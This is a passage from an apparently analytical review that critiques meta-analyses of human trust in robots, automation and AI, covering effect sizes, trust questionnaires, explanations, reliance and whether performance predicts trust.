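However, a more likely explanation for the change of sign is that the joint analysis leaves out one very large positive effect of a robot's error. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the separate analyses include 12 competency results and 14 social results, but the joint one includes only 25. Most subgroup averages are the same in the separate and joint analyses, but the average effect of robot errors on competency trust falls from 1.80 to 0.20. The heterogeneity statistic Q also falls, from 175 for competency alone to 53 for both kinds of trust, although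 adding results should normally raise it.

That effect probably had the wrong sign. Stower and colleagues coded robots that made errors as the human-like condition, because earlier research had found that people see faulty robots as more human. An effect of 1.80 would therefore mean that children trusted faulty robots far more than reliable ones. Only two of the studies measured how errors affect trust. Stower and colleagues themselves report that one found no consistent difference and the other found that a robot lost credibility after giving a wrong hint.

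With the sign corrected, the separate analysis might also show a negative effect on competency trust. But part of that effect would come from children trusting a robot less after it makes a mistake, which has nothing to do with whether the robot looks or acts human.

Seven of the 20 measures of social trust came from comparisons of a robot with a person, where the person counted as the human-like condition. These results could help a school decide whether to use a robot interviewer, but not how to design one. A separate analysis, which found that children liked the human-like condition less (d = −0.54), also included comparisons of robots with people. Children liked the robots considerably more in those comparisons, which partly explains the overall result.

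The studies were also small. Experiments that compared separate groups averaged 34 children, which gave them about an 11% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. Stower and colleagues calculate that a reliable test would need 491 children in each group. The lack of a significant effect on social trust is therefore no reason to think that human-like design leaves it unchanged.

### Vulnerability

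Most definitions of trust include vulnerability, but experimenters rarely vary it. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, tried to estimate its role from existing experiments. They sorted 21 studies with 36 effect sizes into four categories, according to what made the user vulnerable:

1. The user relies on a robot to complete a task without knowing how competent it is.
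2. The robot asks for personal information, and the user doesn't know what will happen to it.
3. The user plays an economic game with a robot and could lose money.
4. The user is close to a large, heavy robot.

They then fitted a multilevel model, which groups effect sizes by study, and used two levels because that fitted better than three. After they removed four outlying results, the average effect was g = 0.33, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.46 and a prediction interval from −0.12 to 0.78. With the outliers included, the average was similar, at 0.36, but the prediction interval widened to −0.74 to 1.45.

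The experiments varied a robot's voice, gaze, reputation or fairness, among other things, and a positive effect usually means that trust rose in the condition the analysts treated as the improved one. The average of 0.33 therefore indicates roughly how well researchers' attempts to change trust succeed, rather than an effect of vulnerability.

The category averages, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors, are:

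| Category | Studies | Mean g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain competence | 7 | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| Personal information | 4 | 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| Financial risk | 5 | 0.26 | −0.01 to 0.53 |
| Large robot nearby | 3 | 0.13 | −0.44 to 0.70 |

McKenna and colleagues used a model with an intercept to test whether the four categories' averages differ from each other, and found no significant difference (p = 0.53). They also used a model without an intercept to test whether all four averages are zero, which gave p < 0.001. The overall average was already clearly above zero, so this second result adds nothing about vulnerability.

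McKenna and colleagues nonetheless emphasise the second model. They advise designers to concentrate on robots' performance because only the first category is significant on its own. Deeks and colleagues warn that significance in one category but not in others doesn't show that the categories differ. The averages for the first two categories differ by 0.23, with an interval from about −0.24 to 0.70 if the averages are independent.

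The advice about performance has another weakness. In the first category, users were unsure how well the robot would perform, but most of the experimenters varied something other than performance. One compared a robot with a tablet, another compared different patterns of gaze, and a third had a robot make either neutral or vulnerable comments. The clearest difference in performance was between a robot with a learning algorithm and one without. That comparison had an effect of 3.03 and was one of the four outliers the analysts removed.

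Removing outliers also affects the result for large robots. The analysts removed two effects, both from a single study. The three remaining effects have a simple average of 0.07, but including the removed two changes it to −0.27, so people's average response goes from positive to negative.

To measure the effect of vulnerability, researchers would have to give people the same robot and task and vary what they stood to lose. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) at least compares tasks by kind of risk. People did not see automated agents as less competent than human ones on psychologically risky tasks, but social risk largely strengthened their negative views of automated agents. If different risks have different effects, an average across them would be hard to interpret, even in well-designed experiments.

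### Explanations

AI developers often add explanations of a system's answers in the hope that people will trust it more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies of this idea, mostly of AI that doesn't generate text or images. They found a weak average correlation of 0.20 between explainability and trust (confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22), which accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

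The narrow interval comes from the large number of studies, whose results vary a good deal (I² = 78%). The between-study variance is 0.009, so the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.095. An approximate prediction interval is

0.20 ± 1.99 × 0.095, or 0.01 to 0.39.

The next study could therefore find almost no relation or one close to what Hancock and colleagues call large.

Atf and Lewis report no moderator analysis that might explain this variation, although they had suitable data. They count 40 studies with interactive dashboards, 25 with written explanations and 20 with charts or other visualisations, but don't compare the average correlations of these groups. They also count 30 studies that measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, which is puzzling because they excluded qualitative studies that lacked statistics.

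They also don't separate experiments that added or removed an explanation from surveys in which users rated how explainable a system was. Surveys seem to have had considerable weight, because studies had to report the validity and composite reliability of their measures, which are statistics typical of questionnaire research. The mixture matters because trusting an AI may itself make people feel that they understand it, and Yu found a much weaker link between transparency and trust in experiments than in correlational studies.

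Even an experiment that compares screens with and without an explanation may not isolate the explanation's effect, because the explanation also adds information and may make the screen look more professional. A fairer control would show text or graphics of similar length and quality that don't explain the answer.

Knowing who made a tool may affect trust more than an explanation of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool for estimating their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool calculated its results, but it did little to change their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company looking for profit.

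Explanations can also raise trust in a wrong answer. Many systems produce the explanation after the answer by picking out features that favoured it, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose an app classifies a poisonous mushroom as edible and highlights the colour of its cap. A user who doesn't know that a poisonous species has the same colour has a reason to believe the app. Someone who doesn't study the explanation may still take its presence as a sign that the app is competent.

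Ayoub and colleagues tested a model that assessed claims about COVID-19, and its explanations raised people's trust in the model more for false claims than for true ones. Atf and Lewis take this to suggest that explanations may lead people to rely on incorrect information, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that. If the model correctly labelled a false claim as false, people were right to trust it. The result would be worrying only if trust also rose when the label was wrong.

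Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals is more relevant, because the AI made known mistakes. When it was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation did much worse than participants did without AI. However, this comparison can't separate the effects of the explanation and the suggestion. But in Leichtmann and colleagues' mushroom hunt, explanations improved people's choices and made their trust more appropriate.

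A positive correlation between explanations and trust is not necessarily good, because explanations can lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, half of them right, and without explanations people accept 30 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Explanations that make every answer more convincing might raise both numbers to 40. If the explanations instead helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, they might accept 40 right answers and only 20 wrong ones.

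The first kind of explanation raises the number of answers people accept from 60 to 80, and would probably raise their ratings of trust as well. The second kind leaves the number at 60, so a study of overall trust might find no effect, even though people make better decisions. If the AI were wrong more often, the second kind would lower trust.

Atf and Lewis recognise part of this problem. They distinguish between giving people selected information to make them trust a system and giving them all the relevant information so that they can decide for themselves. But they include both under trust, so readers can't tell from their average which kind of explanation produced it. To find out, researchers would have to record how explanations affect trust separately for an AI's right and wrong answers.

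## Trust questionnaires and actual reliance: Razin and Feigh, Patton and Wickens

Most of the pooled effects so far come from questionnaires. These effects are a good guide to how people treat machines only if the questionnaires measure the same attitude and people who report more trust also rely on the machine more, but neither assumption holds up very well.

### What the common scales ask

Researchers most often measure trust with a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate their agreement with seven favourable statements, such as "I am confident in the system", and five unfavourable ones, such as that the system is deceptive or will cause harm. Another favourable statement is "I am familiar with the system", but a nurse could agree with that about a medication robot even if every dose needs checking.

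Jian and colleagues based the scale on a study of words rather than a theory of trust. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) describes how Jian and colleagues cut 176 words to 30, used data from 30 students to group these by similarity of meaning, and turned the groups into statements. The published scale uses the groups for trust between people, which differed from the groups for trust in machines. In the machine groups, "reliability" belonged with "security" instead of "honesty" and "friendship", and "integrity" was no longer linked to "honor".

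The developers also dropped fairly neutral words such as "competence" and "predictable". Razin and Feigh think most of what remains concerns the machine's honesty and good intentions, although researchers often use the scale to find out whether people think a machine works. An older nine-question scale by Muir instead asks mainly whether the machine is predictable and dependable and will stay so.

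Chancey and colleagues (2017) used a third kind of scale in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*. They adapted an existing questionnaire to fit Lee and See's theory that people base trust on what a machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why its designers built it (purpose). The questions cover, respectively, the machine's reliability, how well the user understands it, and the user's faith in it. None of them concerns deception or harm. A pilot who thinks a cockpit alarm is inaccurate but hardly deceitful could therefore give it a middling score on Jian's scale and a low one on the performance part of this scale.

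### Do two popular scales agree?

In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) tested whether the Jian and Chancey scales measure the same thing. They used data from four flight-simulator experiments in which 129 students steered, watched gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm, and filled in both scales.

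Researchers use factor analysis to find groups of statements where people who agree with one also tend to agree with the others, probably because the statements reflect a common attitude. Yamani and colleagues found the expected groups within each scale: trust and distrust in Jian's, and performance, process and purpose in Chancey's. But the overall scores were only weakly related. Jian's trust statements predicted all three parts of Chancey's scale, with small to medium effects, while the distrust statements predicted none.

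Yamani and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are separate attitudes, so a person can have much of both. They advise against the common practice of reversing the distrust answers and adding them to the trust answers. Another explanation is the wording of the questions. Razin and Feigh note that negatively worded questions tend to group together in a factor analysis whatever their content. Some people also agree with almost any statement, which raises both scores and hides a negative relation between them. The two sets of statements may therefore measure the same attitude, with the distrust statements measuring it poorly. Even then, a total score on one scale can't replace a total score on the other.

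The choice of scale changed the results of some of these experiments. In one, students with a harder steering task reported less trust in the alarm on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's. In another, students with three tasks reported more trust on Jian's scale than students with two, but not on Chancey's. A meta-analyst could have recorded either experiment as an effect or as a null result. All the data come from one laboratory and one simple alarm, so the two scales might agree better for other machines.

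### Sixty-two questionnaires and one proposed structure

Razin and Feigh believe that researchers agree more than their questionnaires suggest. They collected 173 experimental papers published up to June 2021 and found 62 different trust questionnaires. The 12 most popular account for nearly half of all uses. A third of the papers used questions the researchers had written themselves, and about one in eight used a single question.

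Many of the 62 questionnaires have had little testing. Razin and Feigh found no published analysis of reliability or validity for 24% of them, and for another 24% they found only a check that people answer the questions consistently. That check can't show that a questionnaire measures trust, since people can consistently answer 12 questions that are all about the wrong thing. Researchers also alter established scales. According to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers changes to Jian's scale, altering a scale's components can easily undo its validation.

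To find what the questionnaires share, Razin and Feigh compared those that split trust into several parts, and sorted the parts into ten factors. One is a person's general faith in technology. Three describe the situation: familiarity with the machine, its resemblance to machines the person already knows, and the feelings it evokes. A fifth, the shared mental model, is the user's sense that they and the machine understand what they are doing together. The next four are kinds of trust:

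- Capability-based trust is the belief that the machine can do its job.
- Affective trust is the belief that it will support the user's goals.
- Structural trust is the belief that it will follow rules and norms.
- General trust is the answer to direct questions about whether the person trusts it.

The tenth factor is the intention to use the machine. Capability-based trust appears in 19 of the 25 questionnaires they counted, affective trust in 15 and structural trust in 9.

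Fifteen studies had tested how such factors are related. Razin and Feigh pooled their results as partial correlations, which measure how strongly two factors are related after a statistical model accounts for others. The table shows seven of the nine relations that are based on at least three studies. The adjusted values use the trim-and-fill method to account for publication bias. Where a relation has an adjusted value, the interval is for that value.

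| Relation | Studies | Partial correlation | Adjusted | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-based trust and general trust | 7 | 0.47 | – | 0.26 to 0.67 |
| Shared mental model and general trust | 7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.57 |
| Structural trust and general trust | 5 | 0.40 | – | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| Affective trust and general trust | 8 | 0.37 | – | 0.17 to 0.57 |
| Faith in technology and general trust | 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
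| Capability-based trust and intention to use | 3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.53 |
| General trust and intention to use | 7 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.66 |

The links between general trust and capability-based, structural and affective trust are similar in strength, and their intervals overlap. Razin and Feigh therefore think it may be a mistake to ask people only about a machine's capability, as many studies do.

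The link between general trust and intention to use is the strongest in the table, but the adjusted figure of 0.63 is doubtful. Correcting for publication bias should normally lower an average, but here it raised all five averages that it changed. That would imply that journals had rejected studies with strong results, which they have little reason to do. The lopsided pattern more likely comes from real differences between the studies, so the unadjusted figure of 0.55 is the safer estimate.

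The interval of 0.60 to 0.66 is also far too narrow. Razin and Feigh estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.16, so a random-effects interval around the unadjusted average would be

0.55 ± 1.96 × 0.16/√7, or 0.43 to 0.67.

Even this treats the seven results as estimates of comparable quantities, which they may not be. Trust has less left to explain in a model that already includes the machine's usefulness.

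The rest of the structure is more tentative. Razin and Feigh report 29 relations, but 15 rest on a single study, and for three of the 29, one study had the presumed cause and effect reversed. The table also contains slips. For instance, it gives the correlation between affective and capability-based trust as 0.66 with an interval from 0.27 to 0.59, which is the interval from the row above.

How much the questionnaires agree also depends on how Razin and Feigh sorted each one's parts. They class ease of use, transparency and the developers' intentions under the shared mental model. But people can find a shopping website easy to use without feeling that it understands them, and a stricter sorting would have produced less agreement.

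Yamani and colleagues' result is compatible with the proposed structure, because two scales can measure different parts of it and correlate only weakly. But if the scales do measure different parts, an average "effect on trust" mixes effects on those parts.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

The 0.55 relates trust to what people say they intend to do. People usually answer the questions about trust and intentions in one sitting, and those who have just called a machine trustworthy may want to sound consistent. In Yu's meta-analysis, trust as an attitude has a pooled correlation of 0.40 with intentions and 0.26 with behaviour.

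Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other statistically explains. Since 0.26² = 0.068, stated trust explains about 7% of the variation in behaviour between people, compared with 16% of the variation in intentions. If trust and reliance both follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people with above-average trust would also rely on the machine more than average, compared with 50% if trust and reliance were unrelated.

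Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed this question directly in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. They describe the average correlation between trust and dependence across people as "quite low" and infer that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Patton's dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), contains an earlier version of the review. It lists 25 individual correlations, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71, from ten papers that compared a questionnaire with behaviour, such as following an aid's advice or switching automation on.

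The dissertation gives the average correlation as 0.15 in one place and 0.13 in another. Patton calls the 0.15 a weighted average, but it equals the simple mean of the 25 values, and weighting them by sample size gives 0.16. A correlation of 0.15 explains only about 2% of the variation.

They do give some papers a lot of influence, though. One paper supplies six of the correlations, with a mean of 0.02, while four others supply one each, all above 0.30. Averaging within each paper first produces ten values with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The random-effects interval is then

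0.23 ± 1.96 × 0.22/√10, or 0.09 to 0.37.

Yu's 0.26 lies inside this interval, so the two reviews are consistent. The link between stated trust and reliance is probably real but fairly weak. The true average may be a little lower than 0.23, because Patton had to leave out at least one non-significant correlation that was reported without its size.

The link varies less than the range from −0.23 to 0.71 suggests. The highest value comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six operators, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 in six people runs from −0.24 to 0.97. Their other experiment, also with six operators, gave −0.16. Correlations in samples of at least 70 people still range from −0.22 to 0.45.

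All these correlations compare different people, so they don't show what happens when one person's trust changes. Suppose an operator rates trust in an aid at 6 out of 7 when it works well and follows its advice 70% of the time. When it works badly, the rating drops to 4 and the operator follows 50% of the advice. A more cautious rater gives the same aid a 4 when it works well and follows 80% of its advice, then a 2 when it works badly and follows 60%. Both rely on the aid more when they trust it more, but the person with the higher ratings relies on it less. To predict whether people will use an aid less after a fault, a designer needs to compare each person's reliance at different levels of trust.

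### When the machine becomes more reliable

Experiments that change a machine's reliability come closer to making that comparison. Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased reliance. For example, if an improvement raised average trust by ten points on a 100-point scale, people might follow the machine's advice only five more times in 100. This fits Yu's finding that performance correlated less with behaviour than with attitudes.

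Patton's dissertation reports that trust and reliance consistently rose and fell with reliability across six papers, even in an experiment that changed only what people believed about the machine's reliability. A study that measures only trust will therefore usually get the direction of a change in reliance right, but readers who assume that reliance changed as much as trust did will overestimate the effect on reliance.

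Reliance may respond less because people also use their own judgement. When the answer is obvious, someone will agree with a good aid and a poor aid equally often, and most experiments count agreement as reliance. Experimenters can instead have people answer first, then show them the advice and record whether they change their answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 used such a sequence.

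Reliability could still affect behaviour partly through trust. In Chancey and colleagues' experiment, people who faced more false alarms trusted the system less, and this drop in trust statistically accounted for part of the change in how they responded to its alarms. Trust did not play this role while the system was silent. Chancey and colleagues propose that trust affects behaviour this way only when people face an obvious choice and take some risk by depending on the machine. An alarm presents such a choice, whereas silence is easy to overlook.

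### Trust and where people look

Researchers can also use eye tracking to record how often people look at the part of a task the machine is handling. Someone who rarely checks a machine is, in a sense, relying on it, and eye tracking doesn't interrupt the task as a questionnaire does. Patton finds an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and this monitoring, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

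The evidence for this is slight. The −0.31 is the mean of three correlations from 41 people, and two of the three come from the same 35 participants in one study. Patton left out a fourth correlation, 0.35, from an experiment in which people who trusted an aid more were more likely to click for more information. Leaving it out is defensible because clicking and reading takes more effort than a glance, but including it changes the average to −0.14.

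*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments in which students or other operators worked alongside automation. People who trusted its performance more looked at it less. Trust based on how the machine works, or on why its designers built it, was not linked to how much people looked at it. A researcher who asked only about the machine's purpose would therefore have concluded that trust and monitoring are unrelated.

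Workload can also change where people look without increasing their trust. Patton cites an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under a heavier workload looked at the automation less and also trusted it less. They probably looked less because they were too busy to check it. Inferring trust from their eye movements would have wrongly suggested that their trust had risen.

### Seventeen army aviators

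Experienced operators might act on their trust more consistently than students do. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study for the US Army, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty military aviators on a computer simulation of cockpit work. The aviators handled four tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others.

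Before the trials, the aviators answered questions about their general readiness to trust technology, and after each trial they completed Jian's trust scale. The computer recorded when they switched on the automation themselves, when they did so after a prompt, and how long they left it on. Aviators who were more ready to trust technology in general also reported more trust in this automation, but neither kind of trust significantly predicted how they used it (all p > 0.48).

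The task and the workload were better predictors. The aviators switched on the automation most readily to track a target and manage resources, which both need continual adjustment. They followed prompts more often when they reported a higher workload, and they performed better when they used the automation more. Ranes and colleagues call the mismatch between what the aviators said and what they did a "belief-behavior gap" and conclude that questionnaires alone cannot predict automation use.

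However, the experiment had only 17 participants, so it could easily have missed a link of the usual size. If the true correlation were 0.26, it would reach significance in only about one in six experiments this size. Repeating the trials adds some information, but less than recruiting more aviators would. The result rules out a very close link between stated trust and use in this group, but is compatible with Yu's average.

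The result for general readiness to trust is less surprising. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, this trait matters most before people have used a machine and less as they gain experience with it, and the aviators had four trials to form an opinion of the automation itself.

### Why the link is weak

Trust is only one reason to use a machine. An operator with too much to do may switch on automation they distrust because they would otherwise have to neglect a task. Patton expected to find this effect across experiments, but the results were mixed. In one experiment, people trusted the automation more and responded more to its alerts when their workload was heavier, but they relied most on the absence of alerts when their workload was light. In another, workload affected neither trust nor reliance.

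Self-confidence is another reason. Two people may both rate their trust in an autopilot at 5 out of 7, but the one who rates their own flying at 3 has more reason to switch it on than the one who rates theirs at 7. In the 1990s, Lee and Moray suggested that people use automation to the extent that their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. A meta-analysis that relates reliance to trust alone leaves out self-confidence. Riley found in 1995 that self-confidence influenced the use of automation even though it was a poor guide to how well people did the task.

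Patton's experiments support the idea. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence was low. Making the task harder didn't change how much they used it, but it didn't lower their self-confidence either. In a second task, where people detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. In a third experiment, perceived workload influenced how much people used the automation. A task may therefore have to feel much harder before people use the automation, however much they trust it.

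Some of the weakness comes from the way researchers design their studies. In most experiments, everyone in a group uses the same machine for the same short time, so their trust varies less than it would among people with good and bad machines. This lowers correlations even if trust matters as much as ever. Suppose trust and reliance correlate at 0.40 in a wide population. In a sample where trust has half the usual standard deviation, the expected correlation is

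0.5 × 0.40/√(1 − 0.40² + 0.5² × 0.40²) = 0.21.

Reliance may also vary too little to correlate strongly with trust, for example if an aid is so good that nearly everyone follows it nearly all the time.

The timing of a questionnaire can also make trust and reliance appear mismatched. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most researchers have measured trust once, at the end of an experiment. A participant may follow an aid closely for 50 trials, see it fail badly, ignore it for the next 50 and then give it a low rating. The data would show moderate average reliance and low trust, although the two may have matched throughout. In Patton's ship-detection task, people also rated their trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the ratings could not show whether either had changed between the easy and difficult levels.

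Better timing and more varied samples would probably strengthen the correlation. But as in the studies of explanations, a rating of overall trust would still not show whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, which Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance. Among the studies they reviewed, seven found that a change such as adding explanations made reliance more appropriate, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, who may find it especially hard to recognise wrong advice.

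## Whether performance is the strongest predictor of trust

Since 2011, the usual view has been that performance raises trust most. Hancock and colleagues concluded from the robot studies that changing a robot's performance influences trust more than changing anything else. Yu, drawing on many more studies, instead recommends that designers and organisations prioritise factors such as information quality, social influence and attitude to technology. Both reached their conclusions by comparing the sizes of pooled effects.

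### The performance results on one scale

Assuming two equal groups, the d of 0.71 from the robot experiments converts to a correlation of 0.71/√(0.71² + 4) = 0.33, and the g of 0.53 for automation converts to 0.26. Yu's experimental correlation of 0.15 converts to a d of about 0.30.

| Machines and year | Factor | Type of study | k | Published effect | As a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
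| Robots, 2011 | Performance | Experiments | 2 | d = 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Robots, 2011 | Performance | Correlational | 5 | r = 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Automation, 2016 | All automation factors | Group comparisons | at most 30 | g = 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Automation, 2016 | All automation factors | Correlational | at most 16 | r = 0.41 | 0.41 |
| AI, 2025 | Performance | Experiments | 29 | ρ = 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AI, 2025 | Performance | Correlational | 38 | ρ = 0.36 | 0.36 |
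| AI, 2025 | Perceived ability | Users' ratings | 8 | ρ = 0.70 | 0.70 |

The automation rows cover more than performance, because Schaefer and colleagues averaged the effects of all the machine's characteristics. The effect of performance alone could be higher or lower. The AI rows are corrected for unreliable questionnaires, but this makes little difference here. Without the correction, the 0.15 would be about 0.14 and the 0.70 would be 0.64.

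Kaplan and colleagues also found that performance significantly predicts trust in AI, but that doesn't show where it ranks.

### The case for performance

In the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, performance had the largest average effect of any category in both the experiments and the correlations. They note that both of the experimental studies found a sizeable effect.

Perceived ability has the highest correlation with trust of the 30 factors in Yu's main table. The other two beliefs about trustworthiness, benevolence (0.27) and integrity (0.20), have much lower correlations. People's trust in an AI seems to depend much more on how competent they think it is than on whether they think it has good intentions or principles.

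The 29 experimental results for AI performance have a confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.20, which excludes zero, so they are evidence that performance affects trust. A designer could reasonably give more weight to this modest causal effect than to the much larger correlation between trust and attitude to technology, which may not be causal.

However, Yu's "experimental" label seems to describe the whole study and not the factor. For instance, 19 of the 24 results on people's experience with AI count as experimental, although participants usually have that experience before the study starts. Some of the 29 performance results may likewise be correlations between trust and ratings of usefulness, from studies that randomised something else. Ratings tend to correlate more closely with trust than manipulated performance does, so the causal effect could be smaller than 0.15.

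Still, Gegoff and colleagues' experiment and the six papers on reliability in Patton's review leave little doubt that there is an effect.

### The case against

The 2011 ranking is weak evidence that performance is the strongest predictor of trust. One of its two experimental studies found that people trusted robots that moved slowly, but moving slowly is not the same as working well. Most of the correlation came from papers that were apparently about machines other than robots.

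In Yu's larger data set, performance ranks only 15th of the 30 factors, with a correlation of 0.24 with trust. The correlations for attitude to technology (0.65) and social influence (0.57) are more than twice as high. Performance also ranks last among the five factors that concern the AI itself, after information quality (0.37), anthropomorphism (0.32), interaction quality (0.31) and transparency (0.26).

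Some of these gaps could be due to chance. The average for anthropomorphism is 0.08 higher than the average for performance, but the interval for that difference is −0.03 to 0.19 if the two averages are independent. The gap of 0.33 between performance and social influence is much too large to be due to chance.

Performance isn't the strongest predictor in the experimental results either. Transparency averages 0.25 across 61 results, compared with 0.15 for performance. The difference of 0.10 has an interval of about 0.03 to 0.17, again assuming the averages are independent.

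Hancock and colleagues themselves describe cases in which trust could not have depended on the user's own experience of a robot's performance. They write that on a number of occasions, military robots ready for deployment never came out of the box, often because they had a bad reputation or seemed complicated to operate. Soldiers who left a robot in its box because of its reputation were relying on what others had said, though the reputation may have begun with real failures.

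Perceived ability is not clearly separate from trust. If it were, performance would again be the strongest predictor. Yu's sample statements for trust as an attitude include that the AI can be relied on or entrusted with work, and that it approaches the task with professionalism. A person who has just agreed that an AI is capable and proficient will probably agree with these too.

Yu argues that judging a specific attribute, such as competence in planning routes, differs from generally expecting the AI to perform as it should. The distinction is reasonable, since someone might think a chatbot competent and still distrust it because of the company that runs it. But questionnaires with such similar statements will not detect the difference well, so the 0.70 is probably too high. The figures for attitude to technology and social influence also rely on self-ratings, so they may be too high as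 well.

The ranking also depends on what counts as performance. Yu includes ease of use in the category, so an AI that is simple to operate and often wrong could score well on part of it. The precision of an AI's information counts as information quality instead, and users' opinions of its competence count as perceived ability. If the eight results for perceived ability moved into the performance category, its average would become

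(0.24 × 24,906 + 0.70 × 2,389)/27,295 = 0.28,

where the other numbers are the participants behind each average. Performance would then rise from 15th place to about ninth, with no new data.

### Why pooled effects cannot simply be ranked

Even with perfect categories and hundreds of studies, the size of a pooled effect would depend on how much the experimenters varied the factor, as Pustejovsky points out about d. For example, if trust rises by 0.03 standard deviations for each percentage point of reliability, comparing a 90% reliable aid with an 80% reliable one gives d = 0.3, while comparing it with a 60% reliable one gives d = 0.9.

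Suppose that adding a face to a robot raises trust by 0.5 standard deviations. An experimenter who varies reliability by 10 percentage points will conclude that the face matters more, and one who varies it by 30 points will conclude the opposite. The two effects are equal at a gap of about 17 points, but there is no obvious reason to treat that gap, or any other, as the fair comparison with adding a face.

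The 2011 robot experiments found effects of 0.71 for performance and 0.47 for attributes. If effects grow in proportion to the gap between conditions, a gap in performance one third smaller would have produced an effect of only 0.47, the same as for attributes. Transparency's lead over performance in Yu's data could have a similar cause. An experiment on transparency can compare a full explanation with none, whereas one on reliability often compares two machines that are both right most of the time. Over 20 trials, an aid that is right 90% of the time makes two errors on average and one that is right 80% of the time makes four, a difference participants could easily miss.

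In surveys, the spread of the factor plays the same role. Imagine nurses at many hospitals, each with its own medication robot, and the same increase in trust of 0.03 per percentage point. If trust has a standard deviation of 1 among nurses with equally reliable robots, and the robots' reliability has a standard deviation of s percentage points, the correlation between actual reliability and trust is

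r = 0.03s/√((0.03s)² + 1).

With s = 2, because all the hospitals bought similar robots, the correlation is 0.06. With s = 15, it is 0.41. If every nurse uses the same robot, its reliability can't explain why some nurses trust it more than others, while their attitudes to technology still vary as much as before. Attitude would then look like the stronger predictor, even if a week of dosing errors would destroy every nurse's trust.

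A fairer test would vary reliability and appearance in the same experiment, over the ranges designers choose from in practice. Meta-analysts could also record the difference in reliability between each experiment's conditions and estimate the change in trust per percentage point, allowing for the possibility that the first few errors reduce trust more than later ones. Yu coded features such as study design and the form of the AI, but not this difference.

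### When the outcome is acceptance and not trust

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) instead estimates the effects of several factors together, using 287 effect sizes from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. Its outcome is acceptance of AI, measured as how much more favourably people responded to an AI than to a human in the same role, in standard deviations. The average was −0.15, with an interval from −0.22 to −0.08, so people slightly preferred humans.

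Li and colleagues coded nine characteristics of the AI as present or absent. They estimated how each one shifts the effect size on its own, alongside the other eight, and in a full model that also includes the task, the users and the study's methods. A positive number in the table means more acceptance of the AI.

| Characteristic of the AI | Effect sizes with it | Alone | All nine together | Full model |
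|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable than humans | 21 | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.475 |
| Human-like | 18 | −0.150 | −0.278 | −0.376 |
| Costs the user something | 8 | 0.279 | 0.502 | 0.368 |
| Acts instead of advising | 153 | −0.171 | −0.216 | −0.335 |
| General-purpose | 37 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.278 |
| Users can see how it works | 7 | −0.199 | −0.358 | −0.255 |
| Users can see what data it uses | 76 | 0.151 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
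| Reliable | 78 | 0.052 | −0.041 | −0.078 |
| High user involvement | 44 | −0.087 | −0.040 | 0.048 |

Capability has the largest estimate in the full model. When each characteristic is tested alone, capability ranks just behind cost, and when all nine are tested together, it ranks third, behind cost and visibility of how the AI works. The cost estimate is unreliable because it is based on eight effect sizes, and Li and colleagues found that a few of these largely determine it.

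The analysts interpret only the full model because leaving out relevant variables can bias the simpler ones. That is a good reason, but the estimate for capability nearly doubles between the first model and the last. With only 21 effect sizes for capable AIs and 22 variables in the model, the final estimate could depend a good deal on which variables they included.

Capability's lead over the other characteristics is also uncertain. In the full model, its estimate is 0.10 larger in absolute value than the estimate for human-likeness. If the two estimates are independent, their standard errors give an interval of about −0.28 to 0.47 for this difference.

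Li and colleagues nonetheless call improving capability and telling people about it the most effective way to increase acceptance, and put the gain at 13.15%. If two groups differ by 0.475 standard deviations, a random person from the higher group has about a 63% chance of scoring above a random person from the lower group. The 13.15% is the gap between that chance and the 50% expected if the groups didn't differ, not a 13% increase in the number of people who would accept the AI.

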